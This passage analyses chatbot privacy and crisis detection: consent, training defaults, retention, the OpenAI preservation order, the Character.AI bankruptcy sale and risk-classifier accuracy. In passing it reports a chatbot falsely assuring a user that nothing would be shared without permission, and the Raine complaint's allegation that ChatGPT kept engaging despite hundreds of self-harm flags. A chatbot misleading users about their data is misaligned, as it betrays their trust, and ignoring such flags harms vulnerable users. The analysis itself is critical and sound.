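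Even a perfect consent form would have missed half the people involved, because each conversation included someone else who had perhaps never heard of the app. Users of today's chatbots also write about other people, such as a violent husband or a suicidal sister, who can't consent through the user's settings page. That is a good reason to remove identifying details even from chats that users have agreed to share. Modern chatbots generate their replies instead of selecting stored ones, which makes word-for-word leaks rarer but still possible.

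Koko, a peer-support service where users post worries anonymously and other users reply, ran into trouble over research. In late 2022, it let these helpers send replies drafted by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, reported on Twitter in January 2023 that about 4,000 people had received support this way, in around 30,000 messages. He said they rated the AI-assisted replies higher than replies people wrote alone, and that response times fell by half. But Koko soon withdrew the feature. Morris wrote that it stopped working once people learned that a machine had helped, because simulated empathy felt weird and empty.

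Critics accused Koko of experimenting on distressed people without informed consent. Morris answered that the feature was opt-in, that users knew about it and that the test was exempt from consent rules. He may have been right about the rules, since American research regulations mainly apply to federally funded work and institutions that choose to follow them. But a helper who chose to use a draft could not consent for the person waiting for help. If recipients first learned about the AI when a message arrived, they had little chance to decide whether to take part.

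Morris reported ratings and response times, which don't show whether anyone got better. His account also suggests an incentive not to tell users about the AI. If people like a reply less when they know a machine helped write it, a trial that tells them will look worse than one that doesn't. Koko could have told users beforehand that some replies might involve AI, without marking which ones, and let them choose replies from humans only.

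### Health data in European and American law

The GDPR treats information about health, including mental health, as a special category that companies may process only if one of a short list of exceptions applies. For a chatbot company, the obvious exception is explicit consent. The list does not include "legitimate interests", a legal ground that lets companies use much ordinary personal data without asking.

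King and colleagues found that every developer whose policy referred to the GDPR claimed legitimate interests as a basis for its data collection. Google still relies on this basis to train on Gemini chats in the EU and the UK, although it relies on consent for Memory and for training on audio recordings. When a chat mentions a diagnosis or a suicide attempt, legitimate interests alone should not be enough. A company that already runs classifiers to detect signs of self-harm has a weak case for saying it can't find health data among billions of messages, though it might also argue that it isn't looking for such data. The European Data Protection Board accepted in December 2024 that legitimate interests can sometimes justify training AI, but its opinion did not cover special-category data, which includes health data.

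In the United States, the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, applies to healthcare providers, insurers and the firms that work for them. It generally does not cover a consumer chatbot, even when someone uses it as a therapist. California's privacy law treats health information as sensitive and lets people limit how companies use it, but does not prohibit companies from collecting it.

Washington State goes further with its My Health My Data Act, which has applied to most companies since March 2024 and covers both mental health data and information that a company infers. A company needs consent to collect such data for anything beyond providing what the user asked for, and accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. The Act defines collecting to include retaining and processing, so on a plain reading, a company needs opt-in consent to train on a Washington resident's account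 of their depression.

Anthropic's *Consumer Health Data Privacy Policy* is one provider's response to laws of this kind. Anthropic says it uses health data to improve its services only in aggregated form, and that it may seek consent for certain other uses. It introduced the policy in January 2026 for people who connect outside health apps to Claude, but the policy's wording also covers symptoms and diagnoses that users provide directly.

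### China's consent rule

China's measures on human-like interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. They apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, and Latham & Watkins thinks the measures are unlikely to cover providers based abroad. Work assistants, study tools and customer service are exempt only if they don't involve continuing emotional interaction, so a general-purpose assistant that many people use as a confidant could be hard to classify.

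The consent rule became narrower between the draft and the final text. CADE's *China moves to tighten rules on using chat logs* describes a draft that required platforms to get explicit consent before using conversations to improve their models. The final Article 16 requires separate consent, meaning agreement to one named use, only for interaction data that counts as sensitive personal information. Latham & Watkins read it that way, and a full Japanese translation, City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), supports that reading. Both versions allow exceptions under other laws.

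Chinese law treats medical information and all personal information about children under 14 as sensitive. This clearly covers a message like "My doctor says I have bipolar disorder", but it may not cover "I don't see the point of the evenings any more", which could matter more. Under the draft, providers would not have had to distinguish between such messages. The final rule lets them use harmless small talk more freely, but they have to identify the sensitive messages, and any they miss may be used for training without separate consent.

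Article 16 also bars providers from giving interaction data to third parties without the user's explicit consent, unless the law provides otherwise. The fines in the measures are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even for harm to someone's life or health. However, Latham & Watkins note that penalties in other laws, such as the one on personal information, take precedence.

### What the main chatbots do by default

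King and colleagues concluded that all six developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence is weaker for Amazon, because its privacy policy didn't mention AI training and the researchers relied on a notice inside its chatbot. They studied policies as of May 2025, with a later update for Anthropic. Policies show what companies allow themselves to do, which may be more than they actually do.

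Newer documents mostly show the same pattern. The table draws on Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* and the documents already named. Its entry on training for Meta AI comes from King and colleagues.

| Chatbot | Training on adults' chats | How to refuse | What refusing does not stop | Use for advertising |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | On by default on Free, Plus and Pro plans | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" or use a temporary chat | Training on a whole conversation if the user rates a reply | Separate ad controls where ads are available |
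| Claude | User must select a setting | Turn the setting off | Use of chats that the user rates or that Anthropic flags for safety review | No ads |
| Gemini | On by default | Turn off "Keep activity" or use a temporary chat | Human review for safety; use of up to 24 hours of chats sent with feedback | Chats not used for ads |
| Copilot | On by default, except in six countries | Turn the setting off | Human review of suspected violations | Possible if the user's settings allow it |
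| Meta AI | On by default | No clear way found in 2025 | – | Yes in most countries, without an opt-out |

Claude, which moved away from opt-in in 2025, is the hardest to classify. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) describes the new arrangement as a choice every user must make to continue using Claude. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, calls it opt-out because Anthropic may train on chats unless the user disables the setting. Allowing training also extends storage from 30 days to five years.

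Exceptions to training opt-outs matter most to the users at greatest risk. Someone who presses thumbs-down because a reply hurt them may release the whole conversation for training, even after opting out. Anthropic may also use flagged conversations to train the models its safety team relies on, whatever the user chose. A decent argument for this is that better detection helps people in the same position. But if disclosing suicidal thoughts triggers a flag, people with the most sensitive conversations have less control over them than other users do.

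Businesses get better terms than individual users. OpenAI, for example, does not train on its business customers' content unless they opt in, so a firm's sales figures are better protected by default than what a student writes about self-harm. The privacy policy of Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, allowed the company to train on chats and voice recordings, according to ConductAtlas' *AI/ML Model Training Using User Data*.

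### Four designs

Hypothetical consent rates help show how much the design of a consent request matters. We can apply them to the earlier estimate that 1.35 million ChatGPT users a week, or 0.15%, show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

Suppose training is on by default, and 10% of all users and 20% of users in distress opt out. The company can then train on chats from 1.08 million people in distress, most of whom never decided whether to allow it. This design yields the most data, but mainly because people rarely change defaults. King and colleagues also object to the label "Improve the model for everyone", which makes refusing seem selfish.

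Suppose that under opt-in, 5% of all users agree, but only 2.5% of those in distress do. The number of distressed people whose chats enter training falls to 33,750. All of them have agreed, but they may have done so months earlier, when they were thinking of everyday chats about things like recipes.

A third design is to train only on conversations from users who opt in, and to exclude the sensitive ones. If a classifier catches 90% of those, chats from about 3,400 distressed people would still enter the training data. If the company trained on conversations by default, the same classifier would miss chats from 108,000 such people, nearly all of whom had not consented, so filtering is a poor substitute for asking. The company should tell users only that it tries to exclude sensitive conversations, since no filter catches them all.

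The last design is not to train on chats at all. King and colleagues cite Apple as a company that doesn't train its AI on user data, and Proton as one that keeps no chat logs. This promise is easy for users to understand and doesn't depend on a classifier. But the company loses a good way to learn how its chatbot fails with real people, and has to rely more on clinicians, invented conversations and complaints.

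The third design is probably best for adults using a general-purpose assistant, with a separate request for sensitive conversations once the person is out of danger. Not training on chats at all seems safer for children, and for companion chatbots whose users may be afraid to refuse.

### Would opt-in starve models of crisis examples?

The main objection to opt-in is that it could make chatbots worse at helping the people it is meant to protect, because a model trained on fewer conversations with people in crisis might learn less about how they write. With the same invented rates, users in distress make up 0.15% of all users but only about 0.075% of those who opt in. If training were the default, they would make up 0.13% of the users whose conversations are used.

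A developer can easily correct the falling share of crisis conversations by counting each one twice in training. The number of conversations matters more, and 33,750 people a week is plenty for a large company. If each person contributed one conversation and one clinician spent five minutes on each, reading a single week's conversations would take about 70 working weeks. A service with 100,000 weekly users would get about four people a week, so the objection is serious there. But a service of that size usually rents its model from a larger developer and could test it on conversations written by clinicians.

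People who raise this objection also overestimate how useful raw crisis chats are, because clinicians would first have to rewrite the chatbot's bad replies. A few thousand well-corrected conversations may well be more useful than a million uncorrected ones, though no published study seems to have compared the two for conversations about suicide.

The people most afraid of exposure are likely to refuse consent, so a model may learn least about the users who are hardest to reach. Counting conversations twice doesn't make up for their absence, so this part of the objection still holds. Training on conversations by default has a milder version of the same problem, since frightened users can opt out or say nothing. A developer could seek out these people by paying volunteers whom clinics and charities recruit after a crisis has passed, and letting them remove whatever they like from a conversation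 before sharing it.

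## Storing, deleting and transferring conversations

Refusing to let a company train on a conversation doesn't stop the company from storing it. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she has been thinking about killing herself, then deletes the chat the next morning. The chat disappears from her screen, but other records of what she wrote may last for weeks or years, including some she has never seen.

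### Where a disclosure goes

| Record | What it is for | What the user can usually do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Live context | The text the model receives before each reply | See most of it; edit a message or start a new chat |
| Chat history | Returning to old conversations | See, export and delete it |
| Long-term memory | Carrying facts into later chats | See, correct and delete saved notes; switch memory off |
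| Safety logs | Flags, risk scores and reviewers' notes | Rarely see them; request a copy where the law allows |
| Backups | Restoring the service after a failure | Wait for the deletion to reach them |
| Trained model | Answering everyone | Refuse future training, but not undo past training |

ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from chats, so a user who deletes a chat also has to delete any memories saved from it, which is easy to overlook. Someone with a violent partner might erase a conversation about leaving but miss the saved note that they are looking for a flat. Memories also go out of date, and a person who was suicidal in March may not want a chatbot to treat them as fragile in November.

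Safety logs are harder for users to access, partly because few people will ask for a risk score they don't know exists. Under the GDPR, people can ask a company for a copy of their personal data, including scores it has inferred about them, and can ask it to correct or erase that data, with some exceptions. The separate right to transfer data to another service covers only what the person provided, so an exported chat history need not include a risk score.

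Some users will send their data requests to the wrong company. OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* does not apply to content that OpenAI handles for business customers, so someone who confides in a small companion app built on an OpenAI model has to ask the app's owner. A clause in ConductAtlas' *Character.ai Privacy Policy* lets Character.AI keep a character that a user has shared with others, even after that user deletes their account and everything else in it. The company advises creators to leave out personal information, but a grieving user who models a character on a dead brother may never read that advice.

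A message is hardest to delete once a model has been trained on it. Training slightly adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, after each piece of text, and no single parameter holds the woman's message. The developer can't subtract the message's effect, because each adjustment depends on the earlier ones and removing one would change every later step. The only exact way to remove it is to train the model again without it, which no developer will do for one person. Researchers have developed "unlearning" methods that need less computation, but it is difficult to prove that they have removed everything.

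Most messages have only a tiny remaining influence on a model trained on them, and nobody could recover their words. The risk of recovery is greatest for text that is distinctive or appears many times. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, cites a warning from European data protection authorities that people can sometimes extract personal information from a model.

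### How long to keep a conversation

King and colleagues found that some developers keep chats indefinitely. Others set time limits, with exceptions. OpenAI normally erases a deleted chat within 30 days. Google's 2025 terms for Gemini let it keep chats for up to three years if human reviewers have read them, even if the user deletes the originals. These chats are detached from the user's account. Anthropic's 2025 terms let it keep a conversation for up to two years if its classifiers flag it as breaking the company's rules, and keep the classifiers' scores for up to seven years.

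Short retention protects privacy because a company can't leak, sell or hand over conversations it has deleted. A five-year archive holds about 60 times as many conversations as a 30-day one, so a thief who copies it gets far more. A former husband's lawyer might also ask for the chats in a custody dispute, and a user who fears this may decide not to confide in anyone.

Longer retention could make later conversations safer, since a chatbot with no record of yesterday's suicide plan may treat today's odd question as harmless. Records are also useful after a death. Sophie Rottenberg's parents learned what she had told ChatGPT only because the log still existed, and the Raine family's allegation that OpenAI ignored its own flags would be hard to test without a record of them. Researchers would also need chat records to compare the conversations of people who died with those of people who did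 not.

These needs require different records. To protect someone in future conversations, a service needs only a sentence or two, such as "mentioned a plan to end her life on Tuesday; declined a helpline", and not everything she said about her marriage. OpenAI's safety summaries work roughly like this. Such a note is mostly useful in the first few weeks. Past self-harm predicts risk for years, but a chatbot can ask about that. An investigation needs the full transcript, but only in a small number of cases. A reasonable policy would be to delete ordinary chats when the user asks, let safety notes expire after a month or two, and preserve whole conversations only after a report of serious harm or at the request of the user, or of the family if the user has died.

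Encryption only partly protects conversations. Most services encrypt them in transit and in storage, which protects them if someone steals a disk. But the company holds the keys, so its staff, a court or a new owner can still get the text. A messaging app can encrypt messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them, but a chatbot's model has to process a message in readable form to answer it. A provider can still encrypt the stored history with a key that only the user has. Its classifiers could then check each message as it arrived, but the provider could not review the conversation after a complaint, and a user who lost the key would lose the history.

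If the company keeps readable chats, it can limit which staff see them. Reviewers can work from the flagged passage with names removed, and the company can record who opened each conversation and why. Identifying the user should require a second step, which reviewers would need only when someone may be in immediate danger.

Temporary chats aren't saved to the user's chat history or the assistant's memory, which is useful for someone whose partner checks their phone. OpenAI still keeps these chats for up to 30 days, and Google's 2025 terms allowed up to 72 hours, so they are less temporary than the name suggests.

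Advertising can create another record of a conversation. If a company infers from a chat that someone is lonely, that inference may stay in their advertising profile after the chat is deleted. Keeping conversations about distress out of the advertising system is simpler than removing the inferences later.

### When a court stops deletion

A court order may also prevent a company from deleting conversations as promised. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. *The New York Times* and other publishers, which were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, had argued that deleted chats might contain evidence. The order covered deleted and temporary chats from consumer accounts, and data from many outside developers. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, or developers who had agreements with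 OpenAI that it would not store their data.

In June 2025, someone who deleted a conversation about a suicide attempt had good reason to expect it to be gone within 30 days. Instead it went into a separate store, which OpenAI said only a small legal and security team could open. OpenAI objected to the court's preservation order on privacy grounds, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in late June. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who had issued the order, turned down individual users who asked to intervene.

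The two sides later agreed to end OpenAI's general duty to preserve newly deleted chats, and Wang approved this on 9 October 2025. The duty ended as of 26 September, after about four and a half months. OpenAI kept the chats it had already set aside, because the publishers could still seek access to them. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million de-identified conversations.

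The order shows how much users' privacy depends on whether a company stores their conversations. Developers with zero-retention agreements had the strongest protection, and few people who confide in a consumer chatbot have anything similar. The order doesn't show that OpenAI misled anyone, since its terms had always allowed for legal obligations.

### The sale of Character.AI

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it deals with its debts. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) said it was seeking to sell or license all or nearly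 all of its assets.

Those assets included the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) describes conversations about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, some of them with characters posing as therapists or physicians. Each chat came with the user's profile, IP address and, for users the company had flagged, a risk score.

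Character.AI stated in its privacy policy, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." Another clause in the policy, captured by ConductAtlas in May 2026, let the company disclose certain information in a merger or a sale of its assets. A lawyer can reconcile the two because selling a list of users is different from selling the business. Many users would not have seen the difference, and the chatbots added to the confusion. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) quotes one that assured a user it would share nothing "without your explicit permission".

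The US Trustee, a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, called the policy ambiguous and on 27 October asked for a consumer privacy ombudsman. An ombudsman advises the court on whether a sale of personal data is lawful and what conditions it should carry. Congress created the role in 2005, after the online toy shop Toysmart tried to sell its customer list despite promising never to.

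Under American bankruptcy law, the relevant policy is the one in force when a company files. Character.AI had revised its policy on 1 July, when it was already looking for a buyer, but the clause on asset sales was already in the May version. People who joined years earlier may have agreed to different terms, so the Trustee wanted the company to produce the older versions and explain how it had told users about changes.

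The company argued that its policy permitted the transfer. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that at a hearing on 30 October, Judge Brendan Shannon encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not insist. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026) reports that the court later ordered the appointment of an ombudsman. The Trustee's notice appointing Lucy Thomson came on 18 November, less than two weeks before the auction.

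By then there was a contract. A group of 39 states and the District of Columbia had set out nine conditions for handling user data, and Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of them in the draft that the company filed in early November. On 14 November it named an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day. Rijo's *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026) sets out the signed terms:

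- The buyer would pay $10 million in cash and take on some liabilities.
- The court would have to approve the transfer of chats "without requiring any further consent of any third parties".
- The buyer would not be liable for users' interactions with the chatbots before the sale.
- Character.AI's assurances about consent, age checks and minors would expire when the sale closed.

In late November, 42 attorneys general, from 41 states and the District of Columbia, objected to the sale. They argued that the buyer could ignore the privacy policy, refuse requests to delete data and resell the chats, and that any sale had to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data. Character.AI had also asked to keep the bidder's backer secret. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Shannon approved Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder only if the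 company named the backer, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney separately won a licence to some of the technology, but not the app or the chat histories, for $20 million. The company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) denies that this is a sale of user data to a data buyer. It says that user information will move with the platform so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chats, and that the buyer will not receive the accounts of under-18 users or data associated with them. Both sales still need Shannon's approval, at a hearing set for 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company expects to complete them around 31 December.

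### What the exclusion of minors leaves open

Excluding minors' accounts is a real concession, and the cash price still more than doubled from the opening bid. But Character.AI can exclude only the accounts it recognises as minors'. The sale might still include chats from a 14-year-old who claimed to be 20, or from someone who confided in a chatbot at 16 and has since turned 18. According to Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, the attorneys general object to the sale of any chats that users created as minors, which covers the second case. The company's announcement also leaves open whether it will delete the data it holds back.

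The models are part of the sale too. Jones points out that Character.AI trained on users' interactions, and that nobody has established whether these included the chats of Sewell Setzer, the 14-year-old whose mother sued the company after his death. Jones wants the court to find out how the company built its models before anyone buys them. The Federal Trade Commission has gone further in other cases. It made WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, destroy models built with data that its Kurbo programme had collected from children under 13, and imposed a similar order on the photo app Everalbum. Destroying Character.AI's models would be much harsher, since it could end the service for adults who rely on it.

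Continuity is the company's best argument for moving the chats. Someone who has talked to the same character every evening for two years could be badly hurt by losing it overnight. But this argument applies only to people who still use the service. The Trustee reported 12 million monthly active users worldwide, while the states cited more than 20 million. If the Trustee's figure is right, at least nine million of the US accounts are dormant or duplicates, and their owners gain nothing from the transfer.

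Adding conditions to a company's sale can win over some critics, as the sale of the genetic testing company 23andMe shows. Its founder's research institute agreed to buy the bankrupt company for $305 million and pledged extra privacy protections. Privacy Daily's *Nearly 20 States Bless 23andMe Sale After New Buyer Announced* (2025) reports that seventeen states and the District of Columbia then accepted the sale, though others still objected. In *Chrome Holding Co* (2025), the bankruptcy court considered whether federal bankruptcy law overrides state limits on transferring personal information. The same question arises in the Character.AI sale, which the attorneys general argue is barred by state law. Character.AI's announcement says its buyer is committed to high privacy standards, but users would be much better protected if the court wrote specific duties into the sale order.

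### Risk scores as property

The risk scores are a small part of the data, but they may be the most problematic. A company that monitors users for danger has to record what it finds, so each safeguard of this kind adds to the sensitive information it holds. The attorneys general did not specify in their announcement which risks Character.AI's scores measured. Any such score is much easier to misuse than a chat, because anyone with the database can sort accounts by score in seconds, while finding vulnerable people among millions of transcripts takes some work. The score may also be wrong, and the user has probably never had a chance to dispute it.

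A new owner has a legitimate use for the scores, which help it identify users who were recently in danger. That is a reason to transfer recent scores for people who choose to stay, but not old scores or those of people who left long ago.

A provider could plan for a sale or bankruptcy while it is still solvent. It could store risk scores separately from accounts, delete them after a few weeks, and promise that no buyer will receive chats or scores unless the user agrees. After a sale, the new owner would invite users to move their accounts, and the old company would delete the data of anyone who hadn't done so within, say, 90 days. If an investigation or lawsuit needed some of the records, a court-appointed custodian could hold them instead of the buyer. The deletion schedule protects users better than the promise, because a bankrupt company can ask a court to approve an unexpected sale of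 any records it still has.

Asking users for consent again would probably lower the price, since many would never reply. The company's creditors would bear the loss, and in a case like this they could include families with claims over a child's death.

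## Recognising risk during conversations

Risk scores like the ones in Character.AI's database usually come from a classifier. Developers train the classifier on thousands of messages that people have labelled, for instance as suicidal or harmless. The classifier then gives each new message a score between 0 and 1.

The company picks a threshold for the risk score and decides what happens above it, such as showing a helpline banner, switching to a more careful model or having a person review the conversation. A lower threshold catches more people in danger but also wrongly flags more people, such as crime novelists and students writing about Sylvia Plath.

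The right threshold depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. An unneeded banner takes a second to dismiss, so a company can show it on weak evidence. Human review exposes a private conversation to a stranger and should require much stronger evidence. One classifier can serve both purposes with a separate threshold for each.

Classifiers can also score the chatbot's own replies. OpenAI says it automatically blocks replies that its classifiers identify as breaching its safety training, with stronger protections for minors and for people who haven't logged in. Judging replies is probably easier than judging users, because the company only has to decide whether a reply is dangerous and doesn't have to guess what someone intends. But it doesn't identify users who are in danger when the chatbot's replies are safe.

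### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclose

The classifier on Claude.ai looks for possible suicidal thoughts and for fiction centred on suicide or self-harm. According to Anthropic, it also looks for users who want advice on helping someone else in distress. When it finds any of these, the site shows a banner with local helplines. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that a separate detection system, not Claude, triggers the banner, and that the company would rather offer support unnecessarily than miss someone who needs it.

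Given that preference, including fiction makes sense because some people write about themselves as characters. Once shown, the banner does not reappear for about two hours. This keeps users from tuning it out, but someone whose condition worsens in that time has to rely on Claude to mention help. Claude models often stop recommending outside help after one refusal. Anthropic describes the system as part of its consumer app, so a companion service built on Claude would presumably need its own.

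OpenAI also changes which model replies when a conversation shows signs of acute distress. In September 2025, it announced that it would soon send these conversations to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, whichever model the user had chosen. By October, it was switching many of them to the faster GPT-5 Instant instead (OpenAI, 2025). Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by blogger Simon Willison that the system decides message by message, that the switch is temporary, and that ChatGPT names the active model when asked.

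Switching models protects people who have chosen an older, less careful one. It can also change the chatbot's manner in the middle of a painful conversation, and Turley was responding to strong reactions from users. It would be fairer to tell users about each switch without waiting for them to ask, though a notice might feel like a rebuke.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which is mainly about violence, says that trained staff review flagged activity in context, including the surrounding conversation and patterns over time. In August 2025, the company had described human review only for users planning to harm others. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) says that review now also covers adults who may be in danger themselves and have named someone for OpenAI to notify. Automated systems flag the conversation, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert the named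 contact, and a small team then reviews the case, ideally within an hour.

None of these documents reports what share of people in danger the classifiers identify, or how often the classifiers are wrong. There is little outside evidence. Moen (2026), in *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, a page from an app company, cites a test in which a consumer health chatbot showed its crisis banner in only 4 of 14 fictional cases of suicidal ideation. With so few cases, the true rate could be from under a tenth to over a half, but even the top of that range would be poor for a crisis banner.

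### One message or a whole account

A company can apply a classifier to one message, a whole conversation, several conversations or everything on an account. Suppose a user wants help writing a note that asks their sister to take the dog. The request is harmless by itself, but it is more worrying if the user said an hour earlier that they were a burden to everyone, and more worrying still if they described a suicide plan in another chat last week.

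Professionals who assess risk combine signs in this way. Peart and colleagues describe guidance from an expert group convened by the American Association of Suicidology. Under this guidance, some signs, such as threatening suicide, warrant immediate help on their own. Others, such as hopelessness, withdrawal or changes in sleep, warrant contacting a mental health professional. In domestic abuse cases, British practitioners use a checklist on which 14 or more "yes" answers would normally send a case to a meeting of several agencies. A Home Office analysis found six domestic homicide reviews in which practitioners said they might have judged the risk differently if they had considered earlier assessments together.

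Assessing messages one at a time also works better for people who state their distress explicitly. Peart and colleagues cite a test in which the model DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit expressions of suicidal ideation but only 51.9% of implicit ones. More context from the conversation should help with interpreting hints, though it can't help when the person gives only one.

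Assessing risk across several conversations requires the company to keep some record of earlier chats, and that record may be wrong. OpenAI evaluated its safety summaries more than 4,000 times and reported average scores of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. If a summary wrongly describes a user who is worried about a friend as suicidal, later replies could be oddly cautious, and the user might never learn why. Accounts can also have more than one user, so a mother's questions about her son's self-harm might be stored in the same record as his homework questions.

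### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good classifier raises many false alarms when the thing it detects is rare. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where a highly accurate test may still flag more healthy people than sick ones.

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If its estimate that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent still holds, that is about 1.8 million people a week. Suppose a classifier has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90% of those people, and 99% specificity, meaning that it does not flag 99% of everyone else. It would correctly flag about 1.62 million people and wrongly flag about 12 million of the other 1,198 million, so only about 12% of the people it flagged would show the signs. The table compares this with a classifier that makes a tenth as many false alarms.

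| | 99% specificity | 99.9% specificity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People with signs, flagged | 1.62 million | 1.62 million |
| People with signs, missed | 180,000 | 180,000 |
| Other people wrongly flagged | 12 million | 1.2 million |
| Positive predictive value | 12% | 57% |
| Reviewers on duty each day, at 100 cases each | 19,000 | 4,000 |

Reviewing a hundred cases in an eight-hour day leaves under five minutes for each. If reviewers worked five days a week, the company would need about 27,000 or 5,600 of them. The right-hand column is also optimistic, because a company that cut false alarms by raising its threshold would miss more people. These accuracy figures are invented, and OpenAI's real ones could be better or worse.

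A larger share of flags are false when a classifier screens single messages. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. At 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, only about 4% of flagged messages would be real cases. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in a thousand, someone who sends 50 messages a week has about a 5% chance each week of at least one false flag. In practice, the false flags would be concentrated among certain users, such as someone writing a murder mystery.

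Many of the 12 million false alarms would probably involve people who are grieving, frightened or very low but show no explicit signs of suicidal planning, and some of them might be glad of a helpline number. That supports showing helpline banners readily, but it is a weak reason to send all 12 million conversations to reviewers.

A second automated check can reduce the number of cases sent to reviewers. Suppose a slower, more capable model rechecks everything the first classifier flagged, keeping 95% of the real cases and discarding 90% of the false alarms. Reviewers would get about 2.7 million cases a week instead of 13.6 million, and 56% of them would be real, but the second check would miss another 81,000 people. The second model may do worse than this if both models misclassify the same messages.

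Companies can also restrict review to the most serious cases or, as with Trusted Contact, to people who have signed up. If 1% of users enrolled and were flagged at the average rate, the number of reviewers needed would fall from 19,000 to about 190. Current staffing seems closer to 190. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages.

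### Detecting distress and predicting suicide

Developers can check a classifier's answers against clinicians' judgments of whether a message expresses suicidal thoughts. They can rarely check predictions of suicide, because nobody can tell from a message whether its writer will die by suicide, and the company seldom learns what happened. A self-harm score of 0.9 indicates fairly high confidence in how the message was classified, not a 90% chance that the writer will attempt suicide.

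Mental health services, which know far more about their patients, often can't predict suicide either. In the British analysis cited earlier, staff had judged 88% of the people who later died by suicide to be at low or no immediate risk. Peart and colleagues add that many of these people had known risk factors, such as self-harm or substance misuse.

A risk rating can be informative and still miss most of the people who die by suicide. Suppose staff rate 1,000 of 100,000 patients as high risk, and 2% of them die by suicide within a year, compared with 0.15% of the rest. The high-risk patients are 13 times as likely to die, but they account for only 20 of about 170 deaths. The other 88% occur in the much larger low-risk group. A chatbot that offered help only to users with high risk scores would also miss most of the deaths, but among far more people.

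Most people rated high-risk also survive. If Litman's rate of three or four deaths per hundred applied to everyone the first classifier in the table correctly flagged, about one in 240 of all the people it flagged would die by suicide over the next couple of years. That is ample reason to ask someone whether they are safe, but not to treat their death as likely.

Saltz and Leibowicz report that clinicians disagree about how far to assess risk at all, partly because people labelled high-risk who are no longer in acute distress may be harmed within the mental health system. Most chatbots have no record of a user's past attempts or self-injury, but a company that collected this history would probably sacrifice a lot of its users' privacy for a small gain in prediction. The British services had their patients' histories and still rated most of those who died as low risk. Partnership on AI also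 describes the predictive power of any assessment as low and constrained by privacy risks.

### The flagged messages in the Raine case

The best-known account of a classifier in use comes from a lawsuit against OpenAI. The *First Amended Complaint*, filed by Edelson PC for Adam Raine's parents, alleges that the company's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. According to the complaint, flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, when he died, and the systems never stopped a conversation.

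These are allegations, but they show how much detection depends on the threshold and on whether flags are assessed by message or by account. If OpenAI had acted only on messages above 90%, it would have ignored 354 of the 377 flagged messages. Counting flags across the account, with a much lower threshold, would have revealed the rise. One flag is weak evidence, but hundreds from the same person need an explanation, which a human reviewer could have looked for in a few minutes.

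The complaint also alleges that the last image he uploaded, a few hours before his mother found him, scored 0% for self-harm risk. If so, no threshold on that score would have flagged it, but a system that considered the image alongside the previous months of conversation might have.

The complaint quotes OpenAI's documentation as saying that its moderation tool detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. That is less impressive than it sounds, because if 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thinking, a program that never flagged anything would be right 99.95% of the time. The company may have measured accuracy on a test set with a much higher share of such messages, but then we can infer little from the figure about ordinary use.

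The family's lawyers argue that OpenAI could have ended the conversations, just as ChatGPT refuses requests for copyrighted books. The comparison is a little unfair, since cutting off a suicidal teenager, unlike refusing to print a book, may do harm. Their better point is that the company, by their account, did not intervene despite all those flags. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's response that the full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause his death. Even if a court agrees, what happened to the flags would still be worth knowing.

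### Long conversations

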